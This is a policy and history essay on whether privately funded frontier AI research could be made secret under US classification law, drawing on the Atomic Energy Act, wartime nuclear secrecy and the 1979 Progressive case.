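# Classifying Frontier AI Research as State Secrets: The Atomic Energy Act Precedent and Security at AI Laboratories

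## What US law can make secret and what AI laboratories keep secret now

A government classifies information when it legally restricts it to authorised people on grounds of national security. The United States classifies war plans, intelligence sources and weapons designs, and since 1946 it has also kept most knowledge of nuclear weapons secret under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Some researchers, officials and commentators now argue that frontier AI should get similar treatment, with classified findings and staff who hold security clearances. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta do most of that research, so the proposal raises the questions of whether the government may declare a private AI researcher's finding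 secret and whether it should.

For now, US law mostly does not let the government classify AI companies' research, because ordinary classification covers only information with some tie to the government, and a company's own research usually has none. Companies keep their research secret today because they want to hide it from competitors. Whether the government should do more depends partly on what the secrets are, because a laboratory holds several kinds and they leak in different ways.

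### What a laboratory has to protect

The most obvious target for theft is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weight files and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), frontier training runs were approaching $1 billion in cost, which makes theft attractive, especially to a country that US export controls cut off from the best hardware. A thief would gain most from unreleased models, which can be months ahead of anything the public can use. The weights could be stolen by a hacker or by an employee with a legitimate account (an insider threat).

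Leaked access to a model is a milder problem than a copied model file, because the company can stop strangers from questioning the model by shutting off access but cannot recall a copy. In July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train or run models better, such as a more efficient design or a cheaper way to produce good training examples. People can record them in documents, share them in conversation or remember them. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and, AI Frontiers reports, obtained information about how the company's researchers design their models.

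Training code and training data fall somewhere in between. They are files, like weights, but a competent reader can learn a method from the code, and engineers need to use it every day. Ordinary documents matter too. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

Evaluation results, the records of tests on what a model can do, are hard to protect because outside testers and government evaluators need them to do their work, and each additional recipient is another place they can leak from. A spy can learn from them that an unreleased model is good at finding security holes and therefore worth stealing, and an attacker can learn how its safeguards fail.

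Laboratories also keep their plans secret, including what they are building, with whom and by when. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the criminal complaint describes a room that executives used to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with the government. If the allegation is true, the recorder could have captured both plans and insights without anyone opening a model file.

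Weights and insights need different protection. Weights are large and a company needs few copies, so it can keep them on a limited set of machines, encrypt them, cap the amount of data that leaves the network and watch for attempts to take them. An insight may fit in one sentence, the people who work with it have to know it, and some of them will take it to their next employer. The main defences are to choose those people carefully and to tell fewer of them through compartmentation, which means giving each person only the information their own work requires. Insights can also stay valuable for longer, because a good training method may be used for both this year's model and next year's, while this year's weights become less valuable once the next model exists.

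Courts may also treat weights and algorithms differently. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If this is right, the government would have more legal freedom to restrict weights, which locks and firewalls are already suited to protecting, than algorithms, which leak by word of mouth.

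### How ordinary classification works

Outside the nuclear field, the rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", the power to make something secret in the first place.
- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
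- The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

For frontier AI research, the government would usually have little trouble finding an official who could classify it, a category that covers it and a plausible harm from disclosure. The obstacle is that the government must also own or control the information. The order's definition of "information" includes the same requirement, so it excludes purely private findings. But the order defines dozens of terms without defining "control", and a government lawyer might argue that some contractual right over a company's work amounts to it.

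Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. They must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and must leave the information unclassified if they have significant doubt that it needs classification at all. Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and government officials who hold a written delegation. No company executive has it. An engineer at a contractor who restates classified material in a new document must mark that document too, but this is called derivative classification because it only carries forward an official's earlier decision.

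To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that the person is eligible to see classified information. A need-to-know is the executive branch's determination that the person requires the particular information for lawful government work, so a Top Secret clearance does not give someone access to all Top Secret information.

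The order bars officials from using classification to restrain competition or conceal lawbreaking, and from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. It is uncertain how much AI research the basic-research rule would protect. A better training method is a very general finding, but it improves models that search for software flaws as well as models that draft letters, and the order contains no test for when a relation to national security is "clear".

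A researcher also could not easily enforce the rule, because the order creates no rights that a private party can enforce in court. People with authorised access can challenge a classification inside the government, but the panel at the top of that process has a docket of over 1,200 appeals, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. More than half of those appeals are on the docket because an agency missed a deadline. The size of the docket suggests that a scientist's challenge could also be slow, although it does not measure how long a scientist would wait, since many of the appeals come from members of the public who want old records released.

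The length of secrecy is another difficulty, because information stays secret for ten years by default if an official cannot name an earlier date for release, and it can stay secret for up to 25. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has existed for less than half the default term.

Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), also criticized the system in October 2026, writing that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes". ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that he ordered a trial of AI tools to help with classification, and that an Air Force notice in August had linked old software to high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg was writing about military documents and data in general, but his criticism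 is relevant to any proposal to put a fast-moving research field under these procedures.

The order was still in force in late 2026. ISOO described it in August as the source of the classification rules, and ISOO's list of official notices, which runs to 4 November, mentions no replacement. According to ExecutiveGov, President Trump has directed agencies to report whether their policies classify more than necessary, but that review does not change the order's conditions. A president could rewrite those conditions by signing a new order, as Obama did when he revoked his predecessors' versions. Mark and Scher do not think the executive branch could reach private AI research this way, and they conclude that agencies would need new authority from Congress.

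### Trade secrecy as the default

Without classification, laboratories rely on US trade secret law, which protects valuable business information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. They use nondisclosure agreements, restrict accounts and are reluctant to publish. Their motive is commercial, and it gets stronger as models become useful for AI research, because a company whose internal model speeds up its engineers has little reason to share that model with rivals.

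Government classification and company secrecy both use nondisclosure agreements, but they differ in important ways. A company can publish or sell its secret whenever it likes, while the holder of a classified document cannot. Company staff answer to their employer under contract and trade-secret law, and usually no government investigator has checked their background. A competitor who discovers the same method independently may use it freely. Stealing a trade secret is a crime, as the Google case shows, but convicting the thief does not make the information secret again.

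Companies will also probably not protect their secrets as well as the country might want. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that they will spend too little because the strongest security is very expensive, isolated networks slow work and deter talented recruits, and each firm can free-ride on fixes to shared software that others pay for. I find no reason in it to think classification is the only remedy. Its own proposals are lighter, including government help against foreign spies and perhaps mandatory clearances for key personnel.

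In congressional testimony for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 said the government has a critical interest both in protecting AI companies' trade secrets and in understanding and monitoring what the companies build. Trade secrecy helps with protection but can obstruct monitoring, since a company may keep its best models from officials as well as from spies.

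### The same method, found twice

Suppose a laboratory uses its own staff and chips, and no federal money, to discover a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Officials could not classify the method, even if they were convinced that publishing it would do exceptionally grave damage, because the government does not own it, did not commission it and does not control it. The laboratory may publish the method, license it or keep it secret.

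Other laws could still restrict the method in limited cases. If the company applies for a patent, the government can impose a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the application's contents. Export controls can restrict sharing the method with foreigners, and officials applied those controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the method concerned the design of nuclear weapons, it would be Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret by definition.

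Now suppose the same laboratory finds the same method under a defence contract, and so produces it for the government. An engineer who believes that the finding needs classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If an official classifies it as Secret, the laboratory cannot publish the conference paper. Only colleagues with both a clearance and a need-to-know may learn about the method, and the laboratory will struggle to use it in a commercial product that uncleared engineers maintain.

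But if a second company, with no federal contract, works out the method a month later and posts it online, the executive order does not stop it, because ordinary classification depends on where information came from. Restricted Data is defined by its subject matter, and Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that it need not belong to the government.

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Installing a commercial model on those networks does not turn the research behind it into government information. The Pentagon also reportedly plans to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data (Engadget, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). The weights of such a model might well count as classified, since derivative classification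 includes generating classified information "in new form". A general training method that the company had already developed at its own expense would remain the company's.

### The position in December 2026

No published statute or executive order classifies privately funded AI research as such. The AI order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models for 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The order covers access to finished models and leaves companies free to publish their methods. The administration's later framework for frontier models is less certain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not released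 the text by mid-October, so outsiders could not check its terms.

Some AI proposals draw on nuclear policy without adopting its secrecy. The ATOMIC Act, a bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have Energy Department laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks while protecting the developers' trade secrets, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) uses nuclear materials as a model for published hazard levels and independent examiners inside the companies. Congress would have to go much further to make a private training method secret from the moment of its discovery, and atomic energy was the only subject on which Quist knew it had ever done so.

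## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear knowledge secret

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, seven years before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. In January 1939 they learned that German chemists had split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that a splitting atom might release neutrons that could split more atoms, and that this chain reaction might power a bomb. He wanted to keep this from Nazi Germany, so he tried to persuade other physicists not to publish.

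### The physicists censor themselves

Szilard started with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if you may die of it. Fermi thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume a chain reaction would happen.

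By mid-March experiments at Columbia had found the extra neutrons. Szilard's circle then proposed a scheme to laboratories in Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would share manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the scheme. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons each splitting atom releases. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), that article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries then began official research programmes.

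Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group expected rivals to publish first and take the credit and the funding. The physicists also gave up on secrecy because they wrongly believed the results were already out. The French had read a news report that mistakenly credited their discovery to an American laboratory. At Columbia, Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had spread, but it was Szilard who had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

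The scheme worked a year later, once Germany was overrunning France. The US government still declined to run it, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, acting through a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones, circulated the others to a few researchers, and promised their authors eventual publication under the original date. APS News (2024) describes a list of 18 nuclear papers that the editor of the *Physical Review* sent to the president of the American Physical Society, giving him a chance to stop their publication. One of them, on the experiments that produced plutonium, had reached the journal in January 1941 and appeared in 1946.

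Even physicists who were willing to withhold their papers could not always tell which results were dangerous. In 1940, Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new material, later named plutonium, that would also split. Within weeks, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they had not connected their work with fission. Silence could also reveal that secret work was under way. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that when Soviet physicists announced a discovery about uranium in 1940, the lack of any American response helped convince them that the United States had a big secret project.

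### The graphite measurement

The best-known result that the physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The absorption was tiny, so graphite, a form of carbon, could work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but his department head, George Pegram, sided with Szilard.

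In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement and got a much higher figure. German scientists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist and Weart both suggest that the German project could have taken a different course if Fermi had published his figure.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account. It translates the German reports and recalculates the measurements with modern data. The correct figure for neutron absorption by pure carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. Fermi got 3.0 and Bothe got 7.5. Both used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, and Fermi's result was close partly because other errors offset that one. Bothe's other problem was that German graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons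 very strongly. He looked for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but burning drives off much of the boron. Fermi ran the same test in the same month and lost boron too.

The German army knew about the boron by early 1942, and in its review of the project it judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. American physicists found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania, and the government gave their graphite order the highest priority in the war economy. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that graphite was worth pursuing, but they would still have needed a way to make it pure enough to use.

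Their argument applies only to Germany. Weart notes that carbon was also neglected at first by Soviet physicists, by the French physicists who escaped to England, and by the British who followed their lead. Withholding the number may have slowed the Soviet project a little, and it probably misled allies as well.

### The Manhattan Project and its spies

Civilian scientists also introduced compartmentation into American weapons research. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a group of senior scientists and officials who organised research for the military, adopted it as a rule to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later said that such rigid compartmentation had not been necessary. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, applied the rule to everything. Quist reports that it significantly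 delayed the work at least once, and that it allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

Most of the government did not learn the project's purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima, but spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British delegation, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos as a teenager, independently passed on information about the same design, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. Both men had official access to what they gave away. Los Alamos scientists had to discuss their work with each other fairly freely to design the bomb, so compartmentation did little to contain a spy among them.

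In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design. Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison in Britain, while the US government never prosecuted Hall.

### The Act of 1946

After the war Congress had to decide which parts of this wartime secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, left basic nuclear science open and restricted only "related technical information", but nobody could find a workable line between the two. In early 1946 news also broke of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada and the United States. Members of Congress worried that the existing Espionage Act was too weak, and they ended up restricting almost everything.

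The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put atomic energy under the control of the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could produce enough of the material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could transfer mined uranium ore without a licence. Inventors could not patent a device useful only for nuclear weapons or for producing fissionable material. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to send the Commission a full description, usually within 60 days, unless a patent application already contained one.

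The Act defined Restricted Data as all data concerning any of these subjects:

- making or using atomic weapons
- producing fissionable material
- using fissionable material to generate power

Data left the category only if the Commission determined that people could publish it "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Ordinary classification starts with an official's decision, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and an official has to act to make it public. Lawyers and officials therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". If a chemist in 1947 had worked out a cheaper way to extract plutonium from reactor fuel, her notes would have been Restricted Data before any official knew about them. Quist points out that someone in her position without a clearance might even lose the right to possess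 their own discovery.

According to Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the law was vague about whether "all data" covered work by people with no connection to the government, although many people in 1946 thought it did. The government has since taken that view, but under rules from 1998 only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about a laser process for enriching uranium.

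The penalties depended on intent. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data to give a foreign country an advantage faced up to twenty years in prison. If the person meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would have either effect faced up to ten years. Acquiring the data with hostile intent carried the same maximum penalties as disclosing it with that intent.

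Criminal penalties apply after a secret has been disclosed, so the Act also let the Commission ask a court for an injunction against anyone it judged was "about to engage" in a violation. An injunction against publishing an article is a prior restraint, and in 1979 the government used this power against the magazine *The Progressive*.

The Act's remaining safeguard was the investigation of staff. Before a contractor's employee could see Restricted Data, the FBI had to report on their "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Commission had to find that access would not endanger national security. Companies had to agree to this in writing before they could get a contract or a licence. The investigations covered employees' friends and political connections as well as any crimes, which soon affected scientists with left-wing pasts.

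### How Congress loosened the Act in 1954

By 1953 the Soviet Union had the bomb, as President Eisenhower acknowledged at the United Nations. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but this required secret information and material that only the government could own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms enter the field under federal licences. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) credits this combination of commercial development and a single federal regulator with helping the United States lead in nuclear technology.

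Congress barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, except to add the design of weapons explicitly, but it changed the test for release. The Commission could now declassify information if publishing it posed no "undue risk". Under the old test, any harm to security was a reason for secrecy, while the new wording allows officials to accept some risk for the sake of science or industry. The Commission also had to review its secrets continuously to see what it could release. Congress kept the criminal offences and the power to seek injunctions.

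Companies needed some information that remained secret, and in April 1955 the Commission began issuing permits that let them use Restricted Data on civil applications in their business. At a United Nations conference in Geneva that summer, scientists from several countries presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret. Quist concludes that the changes of 1954 eventually released much atomic energy information to the public. Energy Department rules from 1998 list 14 areas of nuclear information that officials should presume unclassified and six that they should presume classified.

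The 1954 Act also created a category that officials later named Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. It mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their storage and deployment, which soldiers need to know about without going through the nuclear clearance process. The Commission and the Defense Department may jointly move such information out of Restricted Data if they can protect it adequately as ordinary defence information, but they may not share it with another country without a formal agreement.

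This made the system more complicated, because ordinary classified information, Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data each have their own tests and officials for declassification. When one file contains more than one kind, declassification almost stops, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that atomic scientists founded after the war. The Federation's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reports that in 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to let him move some weapons design information back into the Restricted Data category, which the law did not allow at the time.

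Congress later extended the Act to some unclassified information. The information chapter of the amended *Atomic Energy Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) includes a section on "Safeguards Information" and another that prohibits disclosing certain unclassified information. Regulators asked for the safeguards provision because a private power company's plans for guarding its reactor belonged to the company, and ordinary classification could not cover them.

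### Q and L clearances

The Atomic Energy Commission gave people full access to nuclear secrets through a Q clearance. After 1954 it added the L clearance, for people in industry and elsewhere who needed only Confidential information. The Commission no longer exists, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now grant both clearances.

A Q clearance today makes its holder eligible for Restricted Data at all levels, including Top Secret weapons designs. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, but it also covers Formerly Restricted Data and ordinary classified information up to Secret. Q requires roughly the same background investigation as a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government, and L roughly the same as a Secret clearance. The need-to-know rule applies to both.

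The FBI no longer investigates every applicant. The current law, as published on the government's GovInfo service, lets the department rely on an investigation by another agency that has already given the person a clearance. If an investigation raises doubts about someone's loyalty, the case goes to the FBI for a full inquiry.

### What secrecy cost science

Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania found out early how hard it was to tell what they could publish. They had worked on radar during the war and had never seen a Manhattan Project secret. In autumn 1945 they held seminars on how the bomb worked, using pre-war papers and the Smyth report, the technical history that the government had released three days after bombing Nagasaki. They wanted to show that any competent physicist could work out the supposed secrets. According to Wellerstein, they arrived at implosion, the method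 of squeezing a core of nuclear material until it explodes, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. The government still treated the word "implosion" as taboo.

The physicists submitted their book to the War Department for comment. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised officials to say nothing, because asking for specific deletions would confirm which guesses were right. But Groves insisted that the section on bomb design come out, and the physicists agreed. After the new Commission took over in 1947, its officials wanted to recover the 30 or 40 copies of the original draft, but the publisher had lost the list of recipients, so the FBI asked the lead author to reconstruct it from memory. The book appeared in late 1948 without the section and attracted almost no notice. That same year the Commission held a clearance hearing for a contributor who had worked on the book as a graduate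 student, and counted that work against him.

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four did. John Manley of Los Alamos wrote in *Secret science* that considerable parts of biology, chemistry, mathematics, medicine, metallurgy and physics were advancing "in a secrecy imposed by law".

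Officials also kept some secrets long after rivals had learned them. The United States did not declassify implosion until 1951, two years after the Soviet Union exploded an implosion bomb. Wellerstein notes that even then, the government released it so that prosecutors could use it as evidence in the atomic espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

The clearance system gave officials power over scientists as well as documents. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos during the war and later advised the Commission. In 1954 the Commission held a hearing on his past Communist associations, his honesty with security officers and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, and the Commission agreed by four votes to one. The government lost the advice of one of the people who best understood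 its weapons, and other scientists learned that an unwelcome opinion could end up in their security files. In 2022 the Energy Secretary vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

Supporters of nuclear secrecy can point to the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher observe that nine states have them and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one, and they suggest that Restricted Data may deserve some indirect credit. Even imperfect secrecy could help. A War Department official told the Pennsylvania physicists that he would prefer potential enemies to work out implosion for themselves, and even a few months of extra work for each country would have been a real gain.

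Many Manhattan Project scientists thought that secrecy would achieve little. The founders of the Federation of American Scientists argued in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, and that any delay secrecy caused them would not justify the harm to American science. CERN Courier recounts that Szilard and others at the project's Chicago laboratory warned policymakers that many countries could build bombs if they obtained fissionable material. They thought governments should concentrate on controlling the material, which takes huge factories to produce and which inspectors can count.

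The Soviet project gives this argument some support. Soviet scientists had an excellent description of the bomb in 1945 but did not test one until 1949, and they spent much of those four years finding uranium and building the plants to process it. Congress also moved in this direction in 1954, when it allowed the government to help other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards to stop them from diverting material to weapons.

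The effects of controlling nuclear information and controlling nuclear material are hard to measure separately because the United States controlled both under the same law from the start. No comparable country controlled plutonium but published its bomb designs.

Secrecy and controls on nuclear material overlap, since a state that wants to make its own material has to know how. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch contractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. The designs helped Pakistan get around controls on the material. Secrecy probably did the most good when it covered methods of enriching uranium and producing plutonium. It did less good when it covered the basic physics of the bomb, much of which nine outsiders worked out from published sources within a few months.

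## The Progressive case and AI models that can produce nuclear secrets

The Pennsylvania physicists cut their chapter on bomb design when the War Department objected, so no court had to decide whether the government could censor people who had never seen its secrets. A judge faced that question in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* refused to cut an article on the hydrogen bomb. Lawyers now apply his ruling to AI models, which can combine public facts for any user.

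### An article built from public sources

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, read publicly available material, and by the end of February 1979 had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors thought that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of an important debate. The managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details.

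Within two days, the department's classification officials decided that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite that portion so the rest could be published. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order, and the government sued the next day.

The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government admitted that some of it was public but said the article also contained a core that nobody had published. More broadly, it claimed it could restrict even public facts if someone combined them in a way that would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It saw the danger in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

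### The injunction

Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which stops publication until the court can decide the whole case. To grant it, he had only to find that the government would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm if publication went ahead in the meantime, and to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. He relied on written statements from experts and declined to appoint his own because he thought they would only add more opinions.

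The government submitted a statement from Hans Bethe, whose article on the hydrogen bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950. Bethe said the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's manuscript. Warren agreed, finding that public sources suggested several possible designs but none correctly described the type the United States used.

This finding weakens the ruling as support for the government's broader claim. If the article contained concepts that nobody had published, Warren did not need to decide whether a combination of entirely public facts can be secret. He did say that Morland's skill deserved weight, because Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant and guess correctly where facts were missing. He compared this to the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

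Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of a French team in the late 1930s whose equation did not fully account for the way one fission sets off others. The idea seems elementary now, but no physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

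He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as evidence against the magazine's claim that the information was easy to get. This is weak evidence because, by his own account, a country could know the design and still lack the factories.

His main reason was that wrongly stopping the article would infringe a cherished freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. He therefore put the article under the same narrow exception to the rule against prior restraint that covers troop movements in wartime. He compared the worst result of publishing with the ordinary result of censorship, and he didn't estimate how likely the worst result was. A government could use the same reasoning against any research whose worst imaginable result is a catastrophe, including much AI research.

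Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren first proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with clearances, spend ten days trying to settle the deletions. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. When they did not both accept, he issued the injunction.

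### Why no higher court ruled

The order applied to the magazine, the other defendants and the people working for them. In September 1979 the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information as the magazine's article. The government then dropped its case. The entry for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, records a dismissal.

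*The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. Today in CLH's *The Secret That Exploded* reports that independent experts argued the article contained no secret to building a hydrogen bomb. Warren had found the opposite, but the case never went to trial, so nobody cross-examined the experts to find out who was right.

The appeals court did not decide whether information that a private citizen works out can be born secret, or whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress it. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says the trial judge's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. But it is a preliminary ruling, so other courts may follow or ignore it. The injunction became pointless once someone else published similar information. Officials would have the same difficulty with a training method that several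 AI companies were close to finding.

### A student's paper design

Three years before the *Progressive* case, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to persuade the government to guard plutonium better. He described himself as a below-average physics student and argued that if he could design a bomb, "almost any intelligent person could". According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

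Nobody built Phillips's design, so it is weaker evidence than a working bomb would have been, but officials took it seriously enough to restrict it. Phillips and Morland both contributed by finding scattered facts and working out how they fitted together, which few people in the 1970s had the skill and patience to do. A capable AI model can do some of that work for anyone.

This makes Warren's reasoning hard to apply, because his case for treating the article as secret depended partly on how much skill it took to write. If millions of people can get the same synthesis by typing a question, the synthesis is more dangerous but harder to describe as a secret.

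### When an AI model's answer could be Restricted Data

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton, argue that the Atomic Energy Act already applies to AI models. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, they say, the answer may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions entirely from public sources. They think there is "a high chance" of liability in that case. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

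The first part of this is plausible if Restricted Data covers private work, as the government maintains. But "a high chance" seems too strong when the main support is one preliminary ruling about an article that the judge believed contained unpublished concepts. No court has decided any of these questions about AI outputs:

- Does a company "communicate" an answer that its model generates at a user's request? Warren held that the word includes publishing in a magazine, but Morland's editors had read the article and chosen to print it.
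- Is a wrong answer Restricted Data? The definition does not say that data must be correct, though Warren relied on the article's accuracy. Models can produce confident technical nonsense, and a court may not want to treat it as a state secret.
- Who decides? The Energy Secretary or the Deputy Secretary must rule personally on privately generated information, which is manageable for one magazine article but not for large numbers of chatbot answers.

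### Weights and filters

Model weights are harder to fit into the Act. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an open model's weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the weights may be born secret from the moment training put the information there. Perhaps only the particular weights that hold the information would be secret. If a company can prevent the model from communicating the information, only the model's outputs might be secret, not the model itself.

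They therefore treat open and closed models differently. Anyone may download an open model's weights and run the model without filters, and the developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them. A company that keeps its weights private can check each question and answer, block the dangerous ones and improve its filter when someone gets around it.

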